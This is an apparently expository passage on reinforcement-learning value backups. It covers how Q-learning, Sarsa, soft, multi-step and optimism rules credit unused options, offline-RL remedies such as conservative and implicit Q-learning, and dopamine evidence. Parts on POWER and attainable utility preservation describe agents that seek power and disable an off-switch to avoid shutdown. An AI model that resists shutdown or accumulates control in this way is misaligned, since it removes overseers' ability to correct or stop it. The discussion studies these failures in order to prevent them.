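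This rule gives values between the on-policy average and the maximum, depending on the temperature. If the reference policy is the agent's habit in J, the value is 1.54 at a temperature of 0.1, 1.01 at 1 and 0.97 at 5. The value approaches Q-learning's 2 as the temperature falls to zero and Expected Sarsa's 0.92 as the temperature rises. Expectile backups, which matter mainly when actions are missing from the data, also give values between an average and a maximum.

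*Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) uses the behavior policy as the reference and estimates the log-sum-exp directly with a form of regression. An option that the behavior policy never takes has zero weight, so it gets no credit, however high its estimate.

### Averaging over random choices

A learner can also value each state as if the agent will choose at random from then on. Researchers have also applied this rule to language models. The rule gives J a value of about −1.67, which is 2.67 below K's value, as Sarsa does with records of random exits. Adding y alone to the corridor raises the corridor's value by 0.5, and adding z alone lowers it by 4.5.

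This rule gives y some credit even if the agent never takes it, but it also lowers the state's value for harmful options the agent avoids. One good exit among many bad ones has little effect on the average. Extra exits with the same reward add nothing. The values are correct for an agent that chooses at random, but they may rank states wrongly for any other agent, as they do here for one that would take y.

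### Returns over several steps

The rules so far use one-step targets. A multi-step target, like the three-step one that led Rainbow to avoid the whisky, adds up the rewards along the agent's own path and uses the value of the best option only at the end.

The same learner can therefore credit an option from one distance but not from another. Suppose a lobby leads to the room with the door to J, and the agent always goes through that door. With two-step targets, the target for the door includes the reward the agent gets on leaving J, which averages 0.92. The target for the step out of the lobby ends at J and uses the highest estimate there, 2. The learner values the door at 0.92 and the step before it at 2, although both lead to J.

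Corrections remove this inconsistency. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, showed that several methods share one form. Each starts from a one-step target, which averages the estimates in the next state over the target policy. It then adds corrections for what the agent experienced later, and multiplies each correction by a weight for every action along the way. The methods differ in this weight, where π is the probability of the action under the target policy and μ its probability under the behavior policy:

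- Importance sampling: π/μ
- Tree backup: λπ
- Retrace: λ times π/μ or 1, whichever is smaller

The parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later steps. With λ at 1 and data from the agent that habitually leaves J by x, the weights are:

| Target policy | Exit taken | Importance sampling | Tree backup | Retrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit itself | x | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
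| The habit itself | z | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Always y | x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always y | y | 100 | 1 | 1 |

With a weight of 0, the learner ignores what followed the exit and relies on its estimates in J, as one-step Q-learning does. Importance sampling gives a rare exit through y a weight of 100, so a small error in the estimate for y produces a very large update. Tree backup never makes such large updates, but it discards useful experience when the agent already follows the target policy, and Retrace avoids both problems.

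Watkins proposed an earlier solution, Q(λ). According to *Reinforcement Learning*, its target follows the agent's path until the first action that is not greedy. When the agent leaves J by x, the path stops at J and the target uses the maximum there, 2. If the target policy is greedy, tree backup and Retrace become the same method as Q(λ), according to *TBQ(σ)* (2019). All three then lose most of the benefit of looking several steps ahead when the agent often takes non-greedy actions, as it does on 99% of visits to J.

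Munos and colleagues proved that if every weight lies between 0 and π/μ, the expected update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. If the target policy becomes greedy over time, the estimates approach the optimal values, even if the agent's own behavior never becomes greedy. They also proved that Watkins's Q(λ) converges, which had been an open question since 1989. A multi-step method corrected this way therefore eventually gives an option the same credit as a one-step method with the same target policy.

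### Optimism bonuses

Some methods add value to an option because the agent has rarely tried it. One such rule in *Reinforcement Learning*, the upper confidence bound, chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln t / N(a))

Here t is the number of choices so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The agent chooses untried actions first. On the textbook's test with ten actions, an agent using the bonus with c = 2 generally earned more reward than an epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1, except in the first ten steps.

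Suppose the agent has visited J 1,000 times and taken x 980 times and y and z 10 times each. With c = 2, the scores are 1.17 for x, 3.66 for y and −6.34 for z. If a designer also used the highest score in the backup, J's value would be 3.66, and the values of earlier states would include part of y's bonus. An agent free to follow the scores would soon take y, and y's bonus would shrink to 0.17 after 1,000 tries in 2,000 visits to J.

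If something keeps the agent from taking y, the bonus for y grows as the agent keeps visiting J. If y had still been tried only 10 times after a million visits to J, its bonus would have grown from 1.66 to 2.35. An optimism bonus can therefore give more and more credit to an option that a supervisor blocks, even though the option itself hasn't changed.

### Learning for many goals

An agent may have to serve many goals, or its designers may not yet know which goal it will have. Suppose each goal assigns every exit a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent pursuing one goal uses only the best exit for that goal, but averaged over all goals, the best of J's three exits gives a reward of 3/4, while K's single exit gives 1/2. In general, the best of n exits gives an average reward of n/(n + 1).

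As at the junction with visible payoffs, the extra exits gain value only because the best choice varies, here from goal to goal.

Turner and colleagues turned this average into a measure of an agent's control over its future, which they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The formula averages over reward functions R, where V*_R is the optimal value for each. It subtracts the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer change, and rescales the rest so that it stays bounded as γ approaches 1. With uniform random rewards, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3. If the agent can visit the other state but must return immediately, POWER is between these values, about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

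"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, for most distributions of rewards. The theorem requires the possible futures from the first state to include a copy of those from the second. "Most" means that if you take any distribution and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions favor the state with more options as favor the other.

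A state with high POWER can still be the wrong next step for a particular agent. In one example, one state gives access to three destinations and another to only two of them. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3, but the first is the better next step for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest.

Averaging over goals also credits extra options only when the agent can use them, which requires a policy that changes with the goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with five final destinations, two of which require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random whatever its goal averages 1/2, so the extra destinations add nothing to its average. An agent that knows how to reach three of the destinations averages 3/4, and one that can reach all five averages 5/6.

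### Penalizing changes in what an agent could do

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, puts this kind of credit to practical use. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, wanted agents to avoid side effects that their designers had not thought to forbid. Their agent learns action values for a set of auxiliary goals that it never pursues. These values come from Q-learning's maximizing backup, so they measure how well the agent could do if it switched to each goal. The agent then maximizes its main reward minus a penalty:

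R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ is the value for auxiliary goal i, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an action would brick up two of J's three exits. The best available payoff, averaged over random goals, would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, a loss of one third. At the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the agent would take the action only if it gained more than 0.22 in main reward.

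The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can do later, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with two versions of AUP on five small grids, giving AUP 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The model-free version compares each action with doing nothing for one step, and the planning version uses a perfect model to look nine steps ahead.

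| Behavior to avoid | Q-learning | Model-free AUP | Planning AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

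Model-free AUP fails the off-switch task because its auxiliary values credit an option that goes unused. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. After one step of doing nothing, an agent trying to stay on could still disable it, so the maximizing backup calculates auxiliary values as if shutdown will be avoided. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1. At the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown. The planning version makes that comparison by simulating inaction until the agent is off. A planning version that penalized only losses in auxiliary value failed the task, as expected.

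Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a network trained to compress screen images from random exploration. The comparison was with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, without any penalty:

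| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Higher | 28% |
| Building among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Removing red cells | Similar | About 75% |

One auxiliary goal may be enough because destroying a pattern reduces what the agent could achieve for many goals. But the benefit varied a lot between tasks, and a much stronger penalty made the agent stop moving.

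Other work uses the same kind of credit differently. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a method by Krakovna and colleagues that rewards an agent for its own ability to complete possible future tasks, whereas AUP would penalize a large increase in that ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's action values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

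### The rules side by side

The table shows how much the value of a corridor with one exit worth 1 changes when other exits are added. The best option is an exit worth 2 that the agent has tried but no longer takes. The inferior option is worth 0 and the harmful one −8, and the agent takes each 1% of the time when it is present. The equal options are nine more exits worth 1. The value estimates are accurate, and rules that use a temperature have it set to 1.

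| Rule | Best option unused | Inferior option added | Many equal options | Harmful option present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, double Q-learning | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarsa, Expected Sarsa | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Soft backup | +1.31 | +0.31 | +2.30 | +0.0001 |
| Soft backup with a uniform reference policy | +0.62 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Average over random choices | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
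| Uncorrected multi-step target, choice along the path | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Uncorrected multi-step target, choice at the end | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum with an optimism bonus | More than +1 | Positive until tried often enough | Positive until tried often enough | Positive until tried |
| Average of each goal's best value | Positive if best for some goal | Positive if best for some goal | Positive if goals rank them differently | 0 if harmful for every goal |

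## What does a neural critic do with actions missing from its data?

The comparison of backup rules so far assumed accurate estimates, but a learner's estimate for an option it has never tried may be wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try the option during training because it learns entirely from recorded data. Designers use this approach when experiments would be expensive or dangerous, as with an untrained robot. Most research on missing actions comes from this setting.

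### From an initial value to a guess

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that Q-learning with a table, trained on a fixed set of records, converges to the optimal values of an altered environment. In that environment, every untried action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial table entry. That is why the junction J was valued at 5 when the agent had tried only x and z and the entry for y started at 5. A designer can prevent this error by choosing low initial values.

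With a neural network, the designer has no such control. The network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so training on x and z also changes its output for y, which might end up at 0.5 or 5.

A maximizing backup can pass this guess to earlier states. Suppose the network puts x at 1, y at 5 and z at −8. An update for the door to J then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a record in which the agent went through the door, received no reward and arrived in J.
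2. It computes the network's estimate for every exit in J, including y.
3. It takes the highest estimate, the 5 for y, as its target.
4. It moves the door's estimate toward 5, and later updates carry the error to the rooms before the door.

A guess of 0.5 for y would have had no effect, because x has a higher estimate. The maximum therefore selects guesses that are too high and ignores those that are too low. An actor-critic method has the same problem even without an explicit maximum, because the actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest.

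The error can also grow without limit. Suppose an action a brings no reward and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0. The records contain only a, but the network's estimate for an absent action b is always 10% higher than its estimate for a. With a discount factor of 0.95, an estimate of 1 for a gives a target of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. If each round of training fits its targets exactly, the estimate rises by 4.5% per round and reaches about 82 after 100 rounds. If the estimate for b were only 5% higher, the estimate for a would slowly fall toward zero.

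### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Trying an action more often reduces the sampling noise in its estimate, but an absent action gets no updates of its own. If the policy that produced the records never leaves J by y, ten times as many records will still contain no exits through y. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks sometimes rated absent actions above recorded ones during training, even with 1 million samples.

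An agent that acts on its own estimates would try the overrated actions and correct the estimates from the results, as it does when initial values are too high. Learning from fixed records gives it no chance to try those actions, so the overestimates remain.

Fresh records from the same source do help with a related problem, which arises when a method repeatedly improves a policy and re-estimates its values from the same records. In each round, the policy shifts toward actions that the critic overrates, and the error carries over into the next round's estimates. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) found that new critics trained on separate records did not show the same upward bias, but their squared errors still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behavior.

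### Two agents learning from the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method for actions that vary continuously, such as the force applied at a joint. An offline agent learned from three sets of records, each produced by another DDPG agent:

| Records | Outcome for the offline agent |
|---|---|
| All 1 million steps of another agent's training, with strong random noise in its actions | Unstable values and poor performance |
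| 1 million steps with weaker noise, shared with the acting agent while both learned | Much worse than the acting agent in every trial |
| 1 million steps by a trained expert | Rapidly diverging values and a failure to learn |

The shared records give the clearest evidence because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them acted. When that agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it, and the records then included the outcome. The offline agent's critic could overrate different actions, and nobody then tried them.

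The offline agent trained on the expert's records failed because those records contained few poor actions. It soon chose actions that the expert never took, and the data included no results that could correct its high estimates for them.

DDPG had no safeguard against missing actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on several Atari games, where existing methods trained on data from a single policy performed worse than that policy.

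### Keeping absent actions out of the target

One remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the records contain for the next state. In J, this gives 1 if the records lack y and 2 if they include it. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment with complete recorded episodes, the table version of this method finds a policy at least as good as the one that produced the records.

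Continuous actions rarely repeat exactly, so the neural version trains a second network to generate actions similar to the recorded ones. The agent then chooses among these by estimated value. In the experiments, the agent matched or outperformed the recorded policy on every task. One set of records came from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a critic with Sarsa-style targets, which use the value of the next recorded action instead of the maximum over all actions, so the critic learned the value of the policy that produced the data. They then improved the policy once, favoring actions with high estimates while keeping it close to the recorded behavior. A bad estimate for an action missing from the data can still distort that improvement, but it is never used in another target.

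With this method, an agent can learn the better action at the junction and still avoid going there. Suppose the records contain the original habit, with x taken 98% of the time. The critic values J at 0.92 and the corridor K at 1. The improvement step can teach the agent to leave J by y, if it allows that large a change. But it also teaches the agent to choose the door to K, because the critic still values J according to the old habit. The new policy earns 1, although it would earn 2 if it went to J.

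### Lowering the value of absent actions

Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, keeps absent actions in the calculation but lowers their estimates. In its most common form, it adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sum-exp term mainly lowers the highest estimates in a state, and the average term raises the estimates for recorded actions.

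Suppose the records contain only x, and the network estimates x at 1 and y at 5. About 98% of the penalty's downward push then falls on y. The penalty also pushes x up, but x has a target of 1 that holds its estimate in place. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes recorded actions as "anchored" in this way. The estimate for y has no such anchor, so it falls, though by −3 it receives only 2% of the push. An untried action's estimate therefore drops even if that action is the best one available.

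Options in the data can lose credit too. If a table stores the estimates and the target policy is fixed, a related version of the penalty lowers each action's value by

α (π/μ − 1)

π is the action's probability under the target policy and μ is its probability in the data. If the target policy always leaves J by y, which makes up 1% of the recorded exits, the estimate for y falls by 99α and the estimate for x rises by α. At an α of 0.01, both estimates are 1.01, so y is no longer valued above x. With more data, a smaller α is enough to prevent overestimation, and y can keep more of its estimated value.

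Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns that the learned policies earned. On records of the Hopper task from a partly trained policy, conservative Q-learning underestimated the return by 7.48. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as clipped double Q-learning does, is the usual form of pessimism in actor-critic methods, but it overestimated the return by 26 trillion. BEAR, which restricts only the policy, overestimated by 4 on these records and by 1,399 on records that mixed several policies.

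### From the average to the best recorded action

Implicit Q-learning, introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, uses only recorded actions but can give the better ones more weight. It trains a state value V to minimize an uneven squared error:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here τ is a weight between 0 and 1, not the temperature of a soft backup. The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the action is worth less than V and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore weights actions worth more than V by τ and actions worth less by 1 − τ. Statisticians call the V that minimizes this loss an expectile.

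Suppose the records show each exit from J a third of the time. At a τ of 0.9, V settles at 1. Exit y pulls it up with a force of 0.9 × (2 − 1) = 0.9, and exit z pulls it down with 0.1 × (1 + 8) = 0.9. Exit x is worth exactly 1, so it doesn't pull in either direction. Other weights and records give these values for J:

| τ | Each exit a third of the time | x 98%, y and z 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
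| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 2 |

When τ is 0.5, V is the average, as in Sarsa. As τ approaches 1, V approaches what *HOFLON* (2025) calls "the maximum value supported by the actions in the data". Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking and running robots and 0.9 for mazes. At those settings, the rarely used exit y gets very little credit, although the method can in principle give it as much as Q-learning does.

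The learner trains its action values separately, with an ordinary squared error and the target R + γV(S′). If it applied the uneven loss to the whole target, it would also favor lucky transitions, so an action that usually fails but once led to a good state would look like a good choice.

The methods compare as follows for the original habit in J. In the middle column, the recorded agent takes x instead of y, so x makes up 99% of the exits.

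| Method | Value of J if y is absent from the data | Value of J if y is 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted maximum | 1 or the guess for y, whichever is higher | 2 |
| Maximum over recorded actions | 1 | 2 |
| Sarsa-style evaluation | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Conservative Q-learning | About 1 | Between 1 and 2, depending on α |
| Implicit Q-learning with τ at 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

### Which targets work best on fixed data

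Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round of improvement with methods that keep re-estimating the value of the changing policy. All versions used the same improvement step. The repeated methods don't take an explicit maximum, but their policies shift toward the actions with the highest estimates, so their targets depend more and more on actions that are rare in the data. The scores come from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data that assigns about 0 to random behavior and 100 to an expert:

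| Robot and source of the records | One round | Several full rounds | Constant alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, partly trained policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker, random policy | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

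One round was clearly better on records from partly trained policies. On random records, the repeated methods did better on two of the three robots. Random records cover more actions, so the later rounds can rely on better estimates. Goo and Niekum (2021) also found in *You Only Evaluate Once* that a method with a single evaluation step was competitive on part of this benchmark.

Mazes produced the opposite result. In the Ant Maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, but the records for the larger mazes contain few good routes or none. The learner has to join useful parts of different routes. Kostrikov and colleagues report these total scores:

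| Method | Nine walking and running datasets | Six Ant Maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One round of improvement | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 692.4 | 378.0 |

On both of the largest-maze datasets, one round of improvement scored 0, while implicit Q-learning scored 39.6 and 47.5. This is because, as in J, a Sarsa-style critic values a place in the maze by what the recorded agent did next, even if a better continuation appears elsewhere in the records. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two methods used different settings, such as network size.

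A higher τ helped in the mazes, but in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ lowered implicit Q-learning's total score by 16.2%. These results suggest that a target closer to the maximum is worth the risk when the agent must combine parts of different episodes, while an average is safer when the recorded behavior is already good but narrow.

*Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Morad, Blumenkamp and colleagues, 2024) applied Q-learning and Expected Sarsa to records of a real robot. The robot had chosen at random among nine movements for 90 minutes, so the data included every type of action. Even so, training was more stable when Q-learning's maximum was replaced with an average over a policy, which required changing one line of code.

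Implicit Q-learning remained a standard method in 2025 and 2026. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes it as a way to estimate optimal values without evaluating actions outside the data. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical τ. At that setting, J would still be worth slightly less than K for the original habit, so a critic trained this way may undervalue good options that the data rarely contain.

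### Choices that no single policy can combine

A maximizing backup can credit a continuation the agent cannot follow, even when the data include every action. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls this error "delusional bias". It arises because a network with a fixed number of weights cannot represent every policy, but each backup picks the best next action separately, even if no single setting of the weights would produce all of these choices.

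Their example has four states in a row. Going onward leads from each state to the next, and from the fourth it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping in state 1 pays 0.3 and leads to state 4 with a probability of 10%. Otherwise, stopping ends the episode, and in the other states it pays nothing. The critic has only two weights, w₁ and w₂:

| State | Estimate for going onward | Estimate for stopping |
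|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w₁ | w₂ |
| 2 | 0.8w₁ | 0 |
| 3 | −w₁ | 0 |
| 4 | −w₁ | w₂ |

An agent that always went onward would earn 2. But a greedy agent goes onward in state 2 only if w₁ is positive, and in state 3 only if w₁ is negative, so it can't do both. The best policy this critic can represent stops in state 1 and goes onward in state 4, and earns an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning does not find the policy worth 0.5. When half the agent's choices are random, the weights settle at about −0.235 for w₁ and 0.279 for w₂. The greedy agent then stops in both states and earns only 0.3. The backup for state 2 assumes the agent will go onward from state 3, but fitting this target raises w₁, which lowers the estimates for going onward in states 3 and 4. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting backups, Q-learning found the better policy.

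More data does not remove the conflict. A larger network could represent both choices in this example, but any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it cannot represent. Lu and colleagues solve the problem by storing several values for each action, together with the choices each value depends on, and discarding incompatible combinations. Their method is impractical for large networks.

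*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty that needs less computation and applies when the network's values conflict with the action choices used to compute its earlier targets. The paper's methods improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically. This suggests that delusional bias matters in practice, though the penalty might also help by making training more stable.

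### From used options to unused ones

A network can also assign value to unused options when trained with Sarsa or any other backup rule. Suppose an agent trains in rooms where each key opens a chest with a reward of 1, and it always uses all its keys. A Sarsa critic correctly learns that each key adds 1 to a state's value. The agent then enters a room with three keys and only one chest. If the critic has learned to estimate value from the number of keys, it assigns a value of 3 to holding all three, although no policy can earn more than 1 there.

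The same could happen with money. If an agent has always spent its coins on something rewarding, its critic may assign value to coins even where there is nothing to buy. In both cases, the values were correct for the training data, and the learning rule did not take a maximum over actions.

A spare key is different from a key that the agent could use but doesn't. If the room had three chests and the agent opened only one out of habit, the optimal value would be 3 and the value of the agent's policy would be 1.

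Experiments support part of this argument. Kumar and colleagues cite tests in which networks trained on narrow data gave incorrect values in other states. These errors did not occur without a network and were less severe when the data covered states and actions more evenly. The tests show that learning about one situation can distort values in another, but they did not involve keys or money, so they do not show that a critic will value a spare key like a useful one.

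One way to test whether the critic gives spare keys any value is to compare its values for two states that differ only in a spare key. This is more direct than checking whether the agent collects spare keys, because its policy could have learned to pick up keys even if its critic gave them no value.

Training in rooms with spare keys could correct the critic. When an episode ends with two keys left over, no further reward follows, so the target for the last step is 0. If the learner can adjust that step's estimate without changing others, a step size of 0.1 brings it from 2 to below 0.1 in 29 updates. Updates to earlier steps then carry the lower value back through the episode.

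For this to work, the network must be able to distinguish spare keys from useful ones, for example from the number of chests remaining. If its input shows only the number of keys, and half the keys in the data are useful, it can at best value every key at 0.5, which is too low for the useful keys and too high for the spare ones.

If the agent can use the extra keys but doesn't, the choice of backup matters again, as it does for exit y in J. But if the agent learns from fixed records in which those keys are never used, the records contain no evidence that either Sarsa or Q-learning could use to correct the critic.

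## Which backup do dopamine recordings resemble?

Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, offer some evidence of what rule animals use to learn from rewards. When an animal picks the worse of two rewards, most recordings look more like Sarsa than Q-learning, because the dopamine signal reflects the reward the animal is about to take. But some recordings fit neither rule, and the animals in these experiments had all used every option many times.

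### Dopamine as a prediction error

These experiments rest on the hypothesis that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, review the evidence from monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice makes the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a picture predicts the juice, the burst comes when the picture appears, and the juice no longer causes one. If the reward is worse than predicted, firing falls below its normal rate. The signal also seems to affect learning. When researchers stimulated a monkey's dopamine neurons along with the reward that a picture predicted, the monkey came to choose that picture more often.

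This pattern resembles the error term in Q-learning and Sarsa, which is the target minus the old estimate. When a picture appears, no reward has arrived yet, so the target is the value of what will follow. The old estimate is what the animal expected just before the picture appeared. If the animal can't tell which picture is coming, this estimate is about the same on every trial, so differences between the bursts reflect differences in the target.

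All the rules have the same target when only one picture appears. Suppose instead that the animal sees two pictures, one followed by juice 75% of the time and the other 25%, and that it picks the better one on three trials out of four. Counting the juice as 1 and ignoring discounting, the targets are:

| Rule | Animal picks the better picture | Animal picks the worse picture |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |
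| Sarsa | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Expected Sarsa | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Q-learning and Sarsa make different predictions only when the animal picks the worse picture. Trials with a single picture show how strongly the neurons respond to each value on its own, which provides a scale for interpreting their responses on choice trials.

### Monkeys that chose the worse picture

Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action*, ran this test on monkeys. They recorded from the substantia nigra pars compacta, one of the main groups of midbrain dopamine neurons. Four pictures predicted a reward with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On most trials, the monkey saw one picture and responded to it. On occasional decision trials, it saw two pictures and had to wait a couple of seconds before choosing one.

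The monkeys chose each picture roughly in proportion to its reward probability, a habit known as probability matching. With pictures at 0.75 and 0.25, this earns juice on 62.5% of trials, compared with 75% for always choosing the better picture. As a result, the researchers had many trials on which a monkey passed over the better picture.

On decision trials, the average burst was nearly the same as the burst for the chosen picture when it appeared alone. Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006) point out in *Choice values*, a commentary on the experiment, that the signal reflected the choice within 200 milliseconds, long before the monkey could act on it. They conclude that the recordings favor Sarsa over Q-learning. The recordings also count against a signal that averages over the two pictures, which both Expected Sarsa and an actor-critic method whose critic ignores actions would produce.

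The match was good only on average. Responses varied much more on decision trials than on single-picture trials, and Niv and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may sometimes have changed their minds while waiting.

### Rats that chose the worse well

Roesch, Calu and Schoenbaum (2007), in *Dopamine neurons encode the better option in rats*, got a different result. They recorded from the ventral tegmental area, another main group of dopamine neurons. In their task, which Roesch and Bryden (2011) detail in *Impact of Size and Delay on Neural Activity*, a rat poked its nose into a port and smelled one of three odors. One odor meant that the rat had to go to the left well for sugar water, another meant the right well, and the third meant it could choose either.

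In some blocks of trials, one well gave its reward after half a second and the other after 1 to 7 seconds. In other blocks, the delays were equal, but one well gave two or three times as much sugar water. The better well switched sides without warning after about 60 to 80 trials, so the rats had to keep learning.

According to *Optimistic neurons* (2007), a news summary of the study, the rats chose the worse reward on nearly 30% of free-choice trials. The neurons still responded as strongly to the free-choice odor as to the odor that sent the rat to the better well. If the better reward is worth 1 and the worse one 0, this matches Q-learning's target of 1. Sarsa's target would be 0 on trials where the rat chose the worse well, and Expected Sarsa's would be about 0.7 on every free-choice trial.

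### Species and brain region do not explain the difference

The monkey and rat studies differed in both species and recording site, and either difference could have caused the disagreement. Some researchers took the disagreement to mean that different dopamine neurons follow different rules. On this basis, *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting* (Morita and Kato, 2014) used Q-learning to model dopamine in rats.

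Hollon (2015), in *Mesolimbic dopamine transmission during decisions involving cost-benefit tradeoffs*, again tested rats and found signals like Sarsa's. He measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, which receives dopamine from the ventral tegmental area. If species or brain region explained which rule the signals resemble, his results should have looked like Q-learning's.

Hollon's design also avoided relying on rare, possibly mistaken choices. One lever gave 1 food pellet for 4 presses. The other gave 4 pellets for 8 presses in some sessions and for 32 to 128 in others. When the 4 pellets required enough presses, many rats preferred the single pellet. Yet on trials with only one lever available, the cue for the less preferred 4 pellets still triggered more dopamine release, because effort hardly affected the signal.

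When these rats could choose and took the single pellet, Q-learning's target should have been the high value of the 4-pellet lever. The dopamine signal instead matched the lower value of the single pellet. This argument assumes that Q-learning's maximum would use the values in the dopamine signal. If it used values that included effort, the single pellet would be the best option, and both rules would predict the low signal. But the signal also followed the rat's choice in sessions with little work, when rats preferred the 4 pellets and occasionally took the single one. Q-learning predicts a high signal on those occasions whether or not the values include effort.

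The result held in two further versions of the task. In one, the cues appeared 5 seconds before the levers. In the other, the rats had to start each trial midway between the levers, so they could not respond to the nearer one.

### Timing, mistakes and long training

Sarsa's target depends on a choice, so a neuron that follows Sarsa can reflect the chosen option only once the animal has decided. Hollon points out that the neurons in the study by Roesch and colleagues began to reflect the rat's choice immediately after the half-second odor, before the rat acted. The response to the better well may therefore have come before the rat decided. Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2011) used the same task in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on orbitofrontal cortex*. According to Hollon, they could simulate their recordings with Sarsa but not with Q-learning.

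Recordings from monkeys also show that the signal changes within a fraction of a second. In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016) recorded 99 dopamine neurons while monkeys chose between a familiar picture and a new one. Between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the pictures appeared, the response reflected how new the picture was, not its learned value. A later response reflected the value of the chosen picture relative to the unchosen one.

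Neither rule predicts this relative signal. A better alternative would lower the signal, but would leave Sarsa's target unchanged and could only raise Q-learning's. The signal may arise because the brain first values the pair of pictures and then registers the choice, so that the second error is the chosen value minus the value of the pair.

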